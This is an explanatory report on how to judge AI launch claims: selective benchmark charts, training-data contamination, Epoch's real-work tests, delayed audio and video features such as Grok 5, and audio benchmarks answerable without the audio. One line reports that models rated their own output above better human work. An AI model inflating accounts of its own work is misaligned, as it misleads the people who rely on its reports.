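A developer chooses which results to put in its launch post. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's charts for GPT-6.2 as "somewhat selected", and some of them include only OpenAI's models. EconoTimes (2026) pointed out that OpenAI gave no score for GPT-6 Astra on GDPval, its own benchmark of professional work, although OpenAI's definition of AGI refers to economic work. The omission doesn't prove the score was bad, but a benchmark that disappears between one launch and the next is worth asking about.

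Independent testers solve the selection problem because they decide what to run and publish. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* credits ARC Prize with releasing both of GPT-6 Astra's scores and the results for every effort level on launch day. Such testers see the model's actions, its visible notes, how long it took and how much it cost.

An outside tester doesn't see the weights, the training data or, usually, the private reasoning. For example, the adapter passes the reasoning back to OpenAI's model in a form that ARC Prize can't read. A tester also can't confirm that the model answering its requests is the one customers will get a week later.

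The benchmark may be faulty too, in which case even a careful independent tester will get an unreliable score. Epoch AI has begun to audit benchmarks. In its latest verdicts, listed by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch verified one benchmark, found three flawed, and had too little information to decide on four.

### Test questions in the training data

If a test's questions and answers were in a model's training data, the model's score partly measures memory. Suppose the model memorised a fifth of the questions and can solve half of the others. It will score 60% on the test and 50% on fresh questions.

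Developers could search their training data for test questions and publish what they find. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index has an indicator for this overlap, and Wan and colleagues found that none of the thirteen companies they assessed disclosed it adequately. So when a rumour spread that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test questions, and Meta's head of generative AI denied it, outsiders could not check either claim.

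Readers can still check how a test is protected from leaks. One safeguard is to use a recent exam. The second paper of AIME 2025 took place less than a week before xAI launched Grok 3, so the model is unlikely to have memorised it, whatever was wrong with the chart. Another safeguard is to keep the questions secret. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) states that the foundation reports top scores only on sets it doesn't publish. The set it uses for commercial models is "semi-private", because the questions have to be sent to models that run on their developers' computers. Only entries that run offline in ARC Prize's own competition can be tested on the fully private set.

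Some training on related material is legitimate if readers know about it. OpenAI trained the December 2024 version of o3 on 75% of the puzzle test's public training set, which exists for that purpose, but a rival model without that training would have been at a disadvantage. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added two new cybersecurity benchmarks because the model's knowledge of past vulnerabilities might have affected its results on older ones. The 100% score on ExploitBench is therefore somewhat doubtful if that benchmark's tasks use old vulnerabilities.

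### From benchmarks to real work

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which makes it harder for a developer to win by choosing a favourable test. The index can hide differences between fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable led on software by 167 to 164. A model's score can also change without any change to the model. By late October Epoch listed Fable 5.1 at 166 overall, probably because it had added more results.

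Epoch tried models on its own work to find out how such scores relate to a job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks that staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The model has to find background information and use the tools itself. Epoch then marks the result against a list of what it would expect from a person. The October round had six models and 11 tasks, and the leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%.

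*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November round, which again tested six models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the index. None of the six met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. A model can average 82% and still miss the employee standard on every task, because a report can have most of the right parts but lack the main finding. The models were bad at picking out the main finding. They also recycled existing ideas and tended to stop at their first attempt.

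Epoch graded the work by hand, which is slow but seems to have been necessary, because the models rated their own output above better work by people.

The 17-point gap is based on few tasks. If the November round had 11, like the one before, the gap is less than the full marks for two tasks. Epoch also set the tasks, wrote the marking scheme and did the marking, and not everyone will share its idea of a good research plan. The finding that no model met the standard on any task is more reliable than the exact gap between two models.

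A second benchmark of professional work reverses the order. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from 14 specialist suppliers, in fields from chip design to law. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but call it bad at software engineering. Part of its lead comes from healthcare and insurance tasks, where it asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. A hospital should probably give that result more weight than Epoch's, and a research institute should probably do the opposite.

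### Does more compute mean a better model?

OpenAI made GPT-5 more capable than GPT-4.5 with less training compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. More recently, DeepSeek's V4-Flash took about a quarter of the pretraining compute of V4-Pro. ARC Prize reported that the 31 July version of Flash scored 61.4% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, while the 13 August version of Pro scored 61.3%. Pro did slightly better on the older ARC-AGI-1, with 90.5% against 89.0%. DeepSeek may have used more compute for later training on Flash than on Pro, but four times the pretraining compute made very little difference on these tests.

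Systems specialised for one benchmark can also score highly. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an open model compressed to run on a single graphics card, which tests theories about each game and saves the confirmed rules in files. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition in nine hours, without internet access. That isn't directly comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%, because the games and the harness were different. Frieder attributes the result to many small design and training choices rather than any single one. On ARC-AGI-2, Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters that reached 35.69%, while Reflection's general-purpose Beam 1.0 has 23.5% in ARC Prize's table. The 76-million-parameter model can't do general tasks such as writing an email, so its score is evidence about only one kind of puzzle.

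The harness experiments need no training. In them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the same public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% and then to 95.35%, with the same weights.

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's first model from a run on more than 100,000 GPUs, is a case on the other side. It scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol in the plain harness, and ARC Prize calls it a "step-function change". Compute probably had a lot to do with that, but OpenAI credits reinforcement learning and alignment research as well as pretraining, and nobody outside the company can separate their effects. Nearly six weeks earlier, Opus 5 had almost quadrupled the previous record. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize attributed that gain to stronger logical reasoning. Anthropic hasn't published Opus 5's training compute, so its result doesn't support either side.

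When a developer trains the same kind of model in the same way but with more compute, as Meta did with the three sizes of Llama 3.1, there is good reason to expect improvement. Compute is not a reliable way to judge whether one company's model is better than another's, and a model still has to be tested even if its developer announces that it used ten times the compute.

### A checklist for launch day

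- Find the exact name and date of the version tested, and check that customers can use it.
- Look for the harness, tools and instructions, and compare only scores that share them.
- Check that every model in a chart had the same number of attempts and the same marking rule.
- Note the effort setting and the cost per task, and see whether the lead survives one setting lower.
- See who ran the test, and which benchmarks from the developer's last launch are missing.
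- Prefer questions that are secret or newer than the model's training data.
- Look for a test that resembles the work you have in mind, and count its tasks before trusting a small gap.

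## How plans for audio, video and other modalities are announced

Outsiders can't test a company's promise that a model will soon understand speech or video until the company releases the model. In November 2025 Elon Musk said that Grok 5 would handle text, images, video and audio, and xAI planned to launch it in early 2026. xAI had not released it by 7 December 2026. OpenAI delivered the speech, live video and image output that it announced with GPT-4o in May 2024, but image output, the last to arrive, took ten months to reach ChatGPT users.

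### Forms of announcement

The table runs from the weakest commitment to the strongest.

| Form | Example | What the developer commits to |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence about future work | SpaceX's prospectus on the next generation of Grok | A direction, without a date |
| Executive's remark | Musk on Grok 5 at an investment conference | Nothing formal, however precise the remark |
| Staged demonstration | Google's Gemini video of December 2023 | A result the company obtained at least once, under conditions it chose |
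| Limited preview | GPT-4o's voice for a small group in July 2024 | A working product for users the company picks |
| Dated rollout | GPT-4o's voice for all "Plus" subscribers in autumn 2024 | A date and a group of users, so that everyone can see a delay |
| General availability through a programming interface | GPT-4o's image input in May 2024 | A documented product that any paying developer can test |

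An application programming interface (API) lets other companies' software send requests to a model and receive its answers. Customers build products on the API, so they notice immediately if a promised modality is missing.

Even a weak form of announcement can have legal consequences if it appears in a prospectus, which is probably one reason prospectuses are vaguer than remarks on stage.

One launch can combine several of these forms. Axios' *OpenAI debuts new model with enhanced real-time voice abilities* (2024) reports that GPT-4o's text and image features began reaching paying ChatGPT users on 13 May 2024, and that developers could use them too. Voice would follow "in the coming weeks", although the model could already hear and speak. Among developers, only a few trusted partners would get access to audio and video at first. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, also presented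 the model's analysis of live video from a phone, but the public couldn't use this feature yet, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI announces new free model GPT-4o and ChatGPT for desktop*.

Second-hand accounts often lose these distinctions. *Faster, Cheaper Multimodality* reported that GPT-4o generates video, although OpenAI had promised video only as an input. The original wording can also change. PC Gamer's *OpenAI unveils GPT-4o with a video of a man making small talk* quotes the launch text as listing text, audio and image inputs. The version now on OpenAI's website, *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), adds video. The edit may just correct an omission, since OpenAI showed video input on launch day, but saving a copy of an announcement makes it easier to hold a company to what it promised.

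### The record so far

| Announcement | Promise | What arrived, and when | Where | Dropped or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, 6 December 2023 | Live spoken conversation about what a camera sees (implied by a video, no date) | Live audio and video, 11 December 2024 | Google's developer tools, as a preview | Nothing, but it took a year |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | Speech "in the coming weeks" | Preview on 30 July 2024; all Plus users from 24 September | ChatGPT; the EU about a month later | Singing, and one of the voices |
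| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | Live video (no date for ChatGPT users) | 12 December 2024 | ChatGPT's phone apps; much of Europe later | Nothing major |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | Image output in the "weeks and months" ahead | 25 March 2025 | ChatGPT, then the API | Nothing major |
| Llama 3, 18 April 2024 | Multimodal models "in the coming months" | Image input, 25 September 2024 | Downloadable weights, but not for EU companies or residents | Speech and video |
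| Grok 5, 14 November 2025 | Text, images, video and audio in early 2026 | Nothing by 7 December 2026 | – | The whole model, so far |

### Google's edited video

Google introduced Gemini with a six-minute video in which a person draws, plays games and moves objects in front of a camera while a synthetic voice comments, apparently live. In the video's description, Google disclosed that it had cut the delays and shortened the answers, but not that the spoken conversation had never happened. A day later, it told Bloomberg that it had given the model still frames from the footage and typed the questions.

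In one scene, the person makes three hand shapes and Gemini names the game as rock, paper, scissors. The real prompt, which Google published in a blog post for developers, contained three photographs of the hand and a hint that the person was playing a game. That is a much easier task than interpreting a moving hand's gestures without being asked.

Oriol Vinyals, a research leader at Google DeepMind, replied that the prompts and outputs were real and that the film illustrated what people could build with Gemini. On that account, the film was evidence that Gemini could understand images and a forecast that it would one day handle live video. Google did not say when. In December 2024, a year after the film, a demonstration of live audio and video with Gemini 2.0 Flash impressed Willison (2024).

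### GPT-4o's ten months

Five months after Google's film, OpenAI stated at the top of its GPT-4o announcement that every video on the page ran at real-time speed. This ruled out one of the edits that had embarrassed Google, but it did not cover when readers could use the features.

ChatGPT's existing voice mode joined three separate models and took 5.4 seconds on average to answer with GPT-4. OpenAI promised that GPT-4o would use a single model and answer in 0.32 seconds on average. It planned to give the new voice mode to a small group of subscribers in late June, but on 25 June it announced a one-month delay, as 9to5Google (2024) reported. In the announcement, also quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI delays release of new ChatGPT voice mode*, OpenAI said it aimed to give all Plus subscribers access in autumn if the product was safe and reliable enough by then. It gave no date for video or screen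 sharing.

OpenAI met both of the new targets. The preview began on 30 July, eleven weeks after the announcement, and Plus subscribers outside Europe started to get the voice feature on 24 September. At least for OpenAI, a revised date given with a list of remaining problems seems more trustworthy than a launch-day promise of "in the coming weeks".

The delivered product did less than the one in the videos. GPT-4o sang in the videos, but OpenAI instructed it not to sing in the preview, according to the system card the company published in August. OpenAI had also withdrawn a voice called Sky in May after the actor Scarlett Johansson complained that it sounded like her.

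Live video arrived on 12 December 2024, seven months after the demonstration. Willison used it to introduce ChatGPT to some chickens by name, and it could tell them apart later in the conversation. Image output did not arrive until March 2025, although *Faster, Cheaper Multimodality* had described it as "coming soon" in its launch report.

Developers waited longest for a finished speech product. OpenAI opened a public test of its speech API in October 2024 and declared it generally available in August 2025, fifteen months after announcing GPT-4o. A company planning a telephone service around GPT-4o in May 2024 would have needed to know which of these dates applied to it.

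### Llama 3 and the missing modalities

The first Llama 3 models, which Meta released in April 2024, handled only text. Meta said that multimodal versions would follow in the coming months but did not specify which kinds of data they would accept or produce.

Meta's July paper on the Llama 3 family was more specific. Meta had attached components called adapters to the language models so that they could take in images, video and speech. It published test results but described the multimodal models as still under development and didn't release them. Someone who read only the results could easily have concluded that the released Llama 3 models could process speech.

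In September, Meta released two models, with 11 and 90 billion parameters, that accept images but produce only text. The July paper had also reported image results for the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, but Meta never released the image version of that model or the speech and video versions. It still kept the promise it made in April, because one added modality is enough to make a model multimodal.

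The licence for the September models bars people living in the EU and companies based there from using the multimodal versions, although they can download the text-only ones. Europeans can still use products that others have built on the multimodal versions, so "available" means something different for end users in the EU than for developers there.

### Grok 5

Musk described Grok 5 in an on-stage interview with the investor Ron Baron in November 2025. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* reported that it would have 6 trillion parameters, double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4. Musk called it "inherently multimodal, so it's text, pictures, video, audio". He also said it would understand video in real time, which he considered essential for artificial general intelligence (AGI). He put Grok 5's chance of reaching AGI at about 10%.

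Musk named the modalities but didn't always say whether Grok 5 would take them as input or produce them as output. Understanding live video requires video input, but he didn't make clear whether the model would also produce video or speak. IBTimes UK wrote that it would "understand and respond across multiple formats", which goes further than what Musk said about video.

The launch date had already moved by then. R&D World described a delay from the end of 2025, with the first quarter of 2026 as the rumoured new date. The later statements come from several kinds of source:

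| Date | Occasion | What Musk or the company said about Grok 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 January 2026 | xAI's funding announcement | "Currently in training" |
| 8 April 2026 | Musk's list of models in training | Models of 6 and 10 trillion parameters, neither identified as Grok 5 |
| May 2026 | SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison | "Currently being trained" at Colossus 2 |
| 4 August 2026 | SpaceX's earnings call | Should launch before the end of the year |
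| 14 September 2026 | Musk's replies on X | May surpass everything now available |
| 10 November 2026 | Musk's reply on X | Should beat Claude Opus 5.5, perhaps in two or three months |

The January post, xAI (2026), gives no size, launch date or modalities for Grok 5. It does list two other products that customers could already use: Grok Voice, which holds spoken conversations, and Grok Imagine, which generates images and video. Musk, however, had promised one model that handles all these kinds of data.

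SpaceX's prospectus is less specific than Musk about the size of the next generation of Grok. According to *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026), the prospectus says it would have "multiple trillions of parameters", a description that a model with two trillion would meet. CometAPI, a vendor's website, paraphrases the filing as promising "deeper multimodal integration". If the paraphrase is accurate, a modest improvement in reading images would be enough to fulfil that promise.

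By August Musk was promoting a different feature of Grok 5, its engineering ability. *SpaceX首次财报电话会议万字实录* (瓦砾村夫, 2026) is a Chinese transcript of SpaceX's first earnings call. In his opening remarks, Musk said that Grok 5 would train on all the data SpaceX had accumulated over a quarter of a century, which would make it by far the strongest engineer. He didn't mention audio or video in those remarks, but he hasn't withdrawn his November 2025 promise.

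In November 2025 and again in August 2026, Musk set a target for Grok 5 that was less than five months away. His remark of 10 November puts Grok 5's victory over Opus 5.5 in January or February 2027, so he may already have given up on the end-of-2026 target. 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) reported that the model was still unreleased on 7 December, more than eight months after the end of the first quarter. The company hasn't published Grok 5's final parameter count or training compute.

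The models that came out in the meantime were smaller. IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026) reported Grok 4.5's size as 1.5 trillion parameters, half the figure Musk had given for Grok 4. Musk also promised a new model "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year, but that pace didn't last. In September he expected Grok 4.8, with 2.5 trillion parameters, to finish training within days, but versions of it were still in beta testing in December.

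His short-range forecasts can be accurate. On the August call he said Grok 4.6 would appear in about a week, and iClarified's *SpaceXAI Launches Grok 4.6, Matching GPT-5.6 Sol on AI Index* (2026) reported its release eight days later, along with its API prices. SpaceXAI promoted Grok 4.6 for coding, visual work and agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

In September, IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026) reported that Musk had also acknowledged that Grok 4.7's multimodal performance still needed fixing. This is little direct evidence about Grok 5, which is a different model, but it suggests that the company hadn't yet solved the problem in its existing models.

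### What models accepted and produced at the start of 2026

Companies often sell speech, images and video through separate models, so a company can offer much more than its main model does. The table shows the main models at the end of 2025.

| Developer and model | Accepts | Produces | Separate models or tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.2 | Text, images | Text | Speech, images, video |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | Text, images, audio, video | Text | Speech, images, video |
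| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | Text, images | Text | None for generating images or video |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Text, images | Text | Images, in Meta's apps |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Text, images | Text | Speech, images, video |

Of the five developers' main models, only Google's accepted audio and video directly, and all five produced only text. The developers have all released newer models since, so this is a baseline for reading the announcements of 2026 and doesn't describe the models now on sale. The best source for those is the API documentation for the exact version. California's transparency reports also list the types of output.

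Training data and app features don't necessarily show what a model can accept or produce, as disclosures about two 2026 models illustrate. OpenAI's EU form for GPT-6 Astra lists audio and video among the training data. That doesn't establish that Astra accepts or produces sound, because a developer can train on recordings, for instance by turning them into transcripts, without letting customers send audio to the finished model. Similarly, users can speak to the Meta AI app, but that doesn't establish that Muse Spark itself accepts or produces sound.

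### Why companies announce early

Companies seldom explain why they announce a modality before it is ready. Google gave a reason after the Gemini film, when Vinyals said it was meant to inspire developers. That is plausible, since developers who expect live video may start designing products for it, but the film also advertised Gemini against GPT-4.

Competition is the most likely motive for OpenAI's timing in May 2024, though OpenAI didn't say so. It presented GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference, when most of the product was still weeks or months from release. The evidence from December is weaker. OpenAI released live video a day after Google's demonstration, but the release was part of a twelve-day series of launches that had begun the week before, so OpenAI may have chosen the date earlier.

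Grok 5 offers some evidence that companies also announce plans with investors and recruits in mind. Musk described the model at a conference held by Baron Capital, which xAI's January post names among the investors in a $20 billion funding round. The post also mentions Grok 5 shortly before an appeal for job applicants. An ambitious plan was useful to xAI long before it had the model to sell. None of this shows that Musk exaggerated to raise money, and he may well have believed the dates.

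### Why delivery takes longer

OpenAI said it postponed GPT-4o's voice to get better at detecting and refusing certain content, improve the user experience, and prepare its computers to serve millions of people in real time.

There is good evidence for the first. At launch, OpenAI warned that audio brought new risks and said it would limit the model to preset voices. Its August system card disclosed that, on rare occasions in testing, the model had unexpectedly imitated the user's voice. A company would have good reason to fix that before giving the feature to millions of subscribers.

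The third reason suggests that serving cost mattered too, although OpenAI didn't mention money. A delay of a few seconds when the computers are busy is acceptable for a written answer but ruins a spoken conversation, so the company needs spare capacity for the busiest hours. Starting with a small group of paying users limits the cost of that capacity, but a company worried only about safety would do the same.

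Meta blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment" for its decision to withhold its image models from Europe. It complained specifically about how privacy law applied to training on Europeans' data. A month earlier, it had paused plans to train on Europeans' public posts at the Irish regulator's request. Meta released the same weights elsewhere, so the restriction wasn't technically necessary. Withholding the models may also have been meant to pressure European regulators, but this is an inference.

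EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reports that the company replaced its software for reinforcement learning and inference with new systems in C and C++, and that Musk gave this as one reason Grok 4.8 took longer to develop. According to 新智元, the rewrite took six to eight months and involved engineers who had worked on SpaceX's rockets and satellites. The work could well have delayed Grok 5 too, although Musk was explaining the development time of 4.8.

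Two other explanations for Grok 5's delay are guesses. SpaceX may have less computing power for Grok because it has rented a great deal to Anthropic, in agreements that 新智元 says involve about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs. Or the company may be holding the model back because it isn't good enough yet. Musk had promised the world's smartest AI "by a significant margin", but IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reported that by November 2026 he was conceding that his next model would trail Claude Opus 5.5. If Grok 5 accepted audio and video but lost to Anthropic on everything else, it would fulfill the promise about modalities but not the promise to be the smartest, which got more attention.

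## Judging whether a promised modality has been delivered

A developer can add speech, images or video to its products by chaining separate models together, attaching a new component to an existing model, or training one model on every kind of data. Users often can't tell which method was used, but it affects how much of a recording or picture reaches the model and what the developer can truthfully claim.

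### Three engineering routes

A chain joins a transcriber, a language model and a speech synthesiser, as ChatGPT's voice mode did before GPT-4o. If all three models already exist, chaining them takes no new training compute, only the compute to run two extra models. OpenAI sells a transcription model that could be used in a chain, GPT-Realtime-Whisper, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. The language model receives only the transcript, so it misses anything the transcript omits, including tone, accent and background noise. The developer can truthfully say that its product supports voice, but not that its language model understands audio.

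Attaching an encoder keeps more of the sound. An encoder is a network that turns a recording into a series of lists of numbers, each describing a fraction of a second. A small second network, the adapter, converts these lists into the format in which the language model receives words. The developer trains the adapter on recordings paired with text, often with everything else frozen. Freezing the language model cuts its training arithmetic from about six to four operations per parameter per token, because the computer doesn't have to calculate updates to the model's parameters.

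A developer can add a modality by connecting an existing encoder to a language model, which can be cheap enough for one person to do. *MiniMind-O Technical Report* (Gong, 2026) describes an open model with about 0.1 billion parameters that accepts text, speech and images. Gong, an independent researcher, froze existing speech and image encoders and connected them to a small language model through adapters. The language model receives only the information the encoders keep, so if a speech encoder discards information about the speaker's mood, training the adapter can't recover it. A developer can truthfully say that such a model accepts audio. Gong also calls the model "speech-native", so the word "native" doesn't prove that a developer trained all the components together.

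In joint training, the developer trains the same parameters on all the kinds of data. Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni is a good example because its weights are open and Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes every stage. The team started with a finished text model, Qwen3, and two encoders, one for sound and one for images and video. It first trained the adapters, then the encoders, while keeping the language model frozen. Next it unfroze everything and trained on a mixture of data. The final stage used longer recordings and videos.

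The mixed stage used 0.57 trillion tokens of text, 0.77 trillion of audio, 0.82 trillion of images and 0.1 trillion of video, half of it with sound. The model has 3 billion active parameters, so this stage took about 4 × 10²² FLOP. If the original text model trained on 36 trillion tokens, as its sibling Qwen3-8B did, the mixed stage added only about 6% to the text model's pretraining compute. The audio encoder was trained separately on 20 million hours of sound. One pass through that audio would take roughly 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a tenth of the mixed stage's compute.

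Jointly trained models lose information too. Qwen3-Omni's software samples sound 16,000 times a second, which removes everything above 8 kHz, and the encoder condenses each 80 milliseconds into one token. About 90% of the encoder's training data was for transcription, so it probably represents words better than music or mood.

In Qwen3-Omni, a "Thinker" writes the reply as text and a "Talker" turns it into speech. The Talker also receives the Thinker's representation of the original sound, so it can, for example, preserve a speaker's tone in a translation. Because the reply is first written as text, a safety filter can change it before anyone hears it.

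| Route | Extra training compute | What is lost | What the developer can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | None, if the parts exist | Everything outside the transcript | The product accepts and produces speech |
| Adapter | Small | Whatever the encoder discards | The model accepts audio |
| Joint training | About 6% of text pretraining for Qwen3-Omni | Detail finer than the sampling | One model trained on all the listed kinds of data |

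Qwen Team also claims that the added modalities didn't weaken the model's text and image skills. Its best evidence is an experiment with three models of the same size: one for text, one for images and video, and one that also trained on audio. Where models shared a type of data, they trained on the same dataset with the same amount of compute. The model with audio scored 81.7% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, against 81.2% for the text model. It gained two points on one image test and lost two on another.

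The released chat model scored below its text-only counterpart on 10 of the 11 text tests in the report, including 76% against 90% on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The two models probably had different post-training, so adding audio may not have caused the gap. A customer who switches models to gain speech will still get weaker text performance on most of these tests.

The successor had a mixed stage almost twice as long, with 4.3 trillion tokens, nearly half of them audio. According to Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), the model has "hundreds of billions of parameters", but the team doesn't say how many are active, so outsiders can't calculate its training compute. The team describes the model as natively pretrained on all modalities, although it too began as a text model.

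Developers can also combine routes. OpenAI's GPT-Live, which has powered ChatGPT's voice mode since July 2026, handles the conversation itself but passes harder questions to GPT-5.5 (Willison, 2026). OpenAI can truthfully call GPT-Live a voice model, but an answer that impresses a user may have come from GPT-5.5.

### Tests anyone can run

The first step is to make a table of inputs and outputs from the documentation for the exact model version. Four of the models below accept the same kinds of data, but their outputs all differ.

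| Model | Accepts | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | Text, images, audio, video | Text, speech |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | Text, images, audio, video | Text, audio |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | Text, images, audio, video | Text |
| Gemini Omni Flash | Text, images, audio, video | Video with sound |
| Gemma 4, sizes E2B, E4B and 12B | Text, images, audio | Text |
| Gemma 4, other sizes | Text, images | Text |

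The Google rows come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) and *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026), and from its notes on the open Gemma 4 family. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) has a similar table for open models. The grid needs a date, because a new version can drop a modality. For example, GPT-Live didn't work with video or screen sharing in ChatGPT at launch, so users who wanted either had to go back to the older voice mode.

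**Tone and sounds.** A tester can record one sentence, such as "That went well", once sincerely and once sarcastically, and ask how the speaker feels in each recording. The tester can then play a dog barking, with no words. A simple chain that transcribes speech and passes the text to a language model will fail, because the two recordings have the same transcript and the bark has none. A pass shows that the information reaches the model, but not how, since a developer could add a sound-labelling model to the chain.

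A refusal doesn't prove that the model can't use the sound. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) explains that the company trained the model not to judge a speaker's intelligence from their voice and to hedge about accents. It also helps to test the model on many recordings. *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025) reports outside researchers' tests of whether GPT-4o could recognise fraudulent robocalls, in which it scored 100% on two datasets and 15.79% on a third.

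One way to test speech input is to ask a model the same questions in typed and spoken form and compare the answers. *AU-Harness* (2025), a toolkit for testing audio models, does this and treats the typed score as the upper limit. A gap may remain even when a model is trained on text and audio together. Qwen Team found that Qwen3.5-Omni gave much worse replies to spoken questions than to typed ones, and had to train it to imitate its own replies to the typed questions.

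To measure response delay, a tester can record a conversation on a second device and time the gap between the end of a question and the start of the reply. Developers' figures tend to describe ideal conditions. Qwen3-Omni's advertised delay of 234 milliseconds, for example, is a theoretical figure for one user at a time. With six simultaneous requests, it rises to 1,172 milliseconds for audio and 2,284 for video. The tester should therefore repeat the measurement at a busy hour and use the typical and slowest times rather than the best one.

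GPT-Live can keep chatting while GPT-5.5 works on the question, so a speed test should time both the first word and the useful part of the reply. To test interruptions, a tester can correct a detail while the model is speaking and check that the correction changes the answer. The model should also keep talking when the tester says "mm-hm".

**Video.** Most models receive video as a series of still frames. Qwen3.5-Omni can take about 400 seconds of video at one frame per second. At that rate, a number shown for a fifth of a second has a 20% chance of appearing in a frame. Testing several clips with the number at different moments gives a rough idea of the frame rate. The soundtrack can be tested with a clip of someone holding up three fingers while saying "five", using separate questions about the fingers and the spoken number.

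A developer may have tested video with the sound off. Qwen Team reports that its larger model scored 83.7% on Video-MME, a set of questions about video clips, with the soundtrack on. A table of vision tests lists 81.9%, presumably with the soundtrack off. The difference is less than two points, so the higher score is hardly evidence that the model understands sound.

### Audio and video benchmarks

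The same model can look excellent or poor depending on the benchmark. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scored 95.9% on Big Bench Audio, which has 1,000 single-question tasks. The model scored 36.1% on Audio MultiChallenge, where it had to follow instructions, remember earlier turns and cope with people correcting themselves over a long conversation. That was the highest of the seven scores in Google's chart. Outside companies ran both tests. For a third benchmark, on booking travel, Google converted text prompts into synthetic speech and ran the test itself, and the model scored 90.8%. For a company building a telephone service, the long-conversation results are the most relevant.

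A high score may also depend little on the new modality, and the best way to find out is to remove the audio or picture and test the model again. *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (Foo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight audio models on three benchmarks with and without the recordings. Without any audio, the models kept 60 to 72% of their scores on average. One question asked for the source of a "moo sound", which a model can answer from the text alone.

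That percentage overstates the problem because some correct answers are lucky guesses. On a test with four options, a model that guessed at random would score 25%, and so would "keep" a third of a score of 75%. The last column of the table gives a fairer measure, which subtracts the chance score from both results before calculating the percentage.

| Benchmark | Model | Full input | Input removed | Chance | Share of above-chance score kept |
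|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU (speech, sound, music) | Qwen3-Omni | 77.4% | 56.6% | 25% | 60% |
| MMAR (audio reasoning) | Qwen3-Omni | 69.7% | 44.1% | 25% | 43% |
| MMAU-Pro (audio, multiple choice) | Qwen3-Omni | 59.5% | 43.2% | 25.9% | 51% |
| VMMU (Vietnamese exams with images) | Average of commercial models | 72.7% | 51.5% | 25.9% | 55% |

The last row comes from *VMMU* (2025), which attributes the remaining correct answers to general knowledge, eliminating options and luck. Other benchmarks seem less vulnerable. In *Modality Fault Lines* (2026), models scored about 16 points above chance with text alone, compared with 45 to 55 points with the full input. On *MedMosaic* (2026), a test with medical recordings, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 60.5% to 38.1% without the audio.

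Foo and colleagues also cut the recordings into two to five pieces and found that only 3.0 to 4.2% of the questions that needed audio needed the whole clip. This figure is probably too low, because they counted a question as answerable from a fragment if the model got it right with any one of the pieces. A model guessing among four options would answer correctly on at least one of five pieces 76% of the time. Their results by subject are more useful. Removing the audio lowered models' scores by about 25 points on MMAU-Pro's speech questions but only 3 on its questions about other sounds, so a good overall score on MMAU-Pro is weak evidence that a model can recognise a siren.

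Video benchmarks have the same weakness. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models on six image and video benchmarks, including Video-MME, with the images and videos withheld. The models kept 70 to 80% of their scores on average, again without any correction for chance. Many described pictures they had not been given. The researchers then trained a small text-only model on the public questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On unseen questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

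The wording of a test can change the score. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did worse when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess. Refusals can also lower a score. On *ESCUCHA* (2026), a Spanish speech benchmark, one text-only model scored 41% without the recordings, compared with 23% for chance and 74.4% for Qwen3-Omni with the audio. Two other text-only models scored near chance, but they had refused many of the questions and asked for the audio, and the researchers marked each refusal wrong. Their low scores therefore don't prove that the questions require listening.

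When a video is missing its picture or its sound, a model may also answer from the one that remains. *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (2025) describes a test in which researchers removed the picture from video clips and asked models what it showed. All but one of the models still scored highly, because they inferred the answers from the sound instead of declining to answer.

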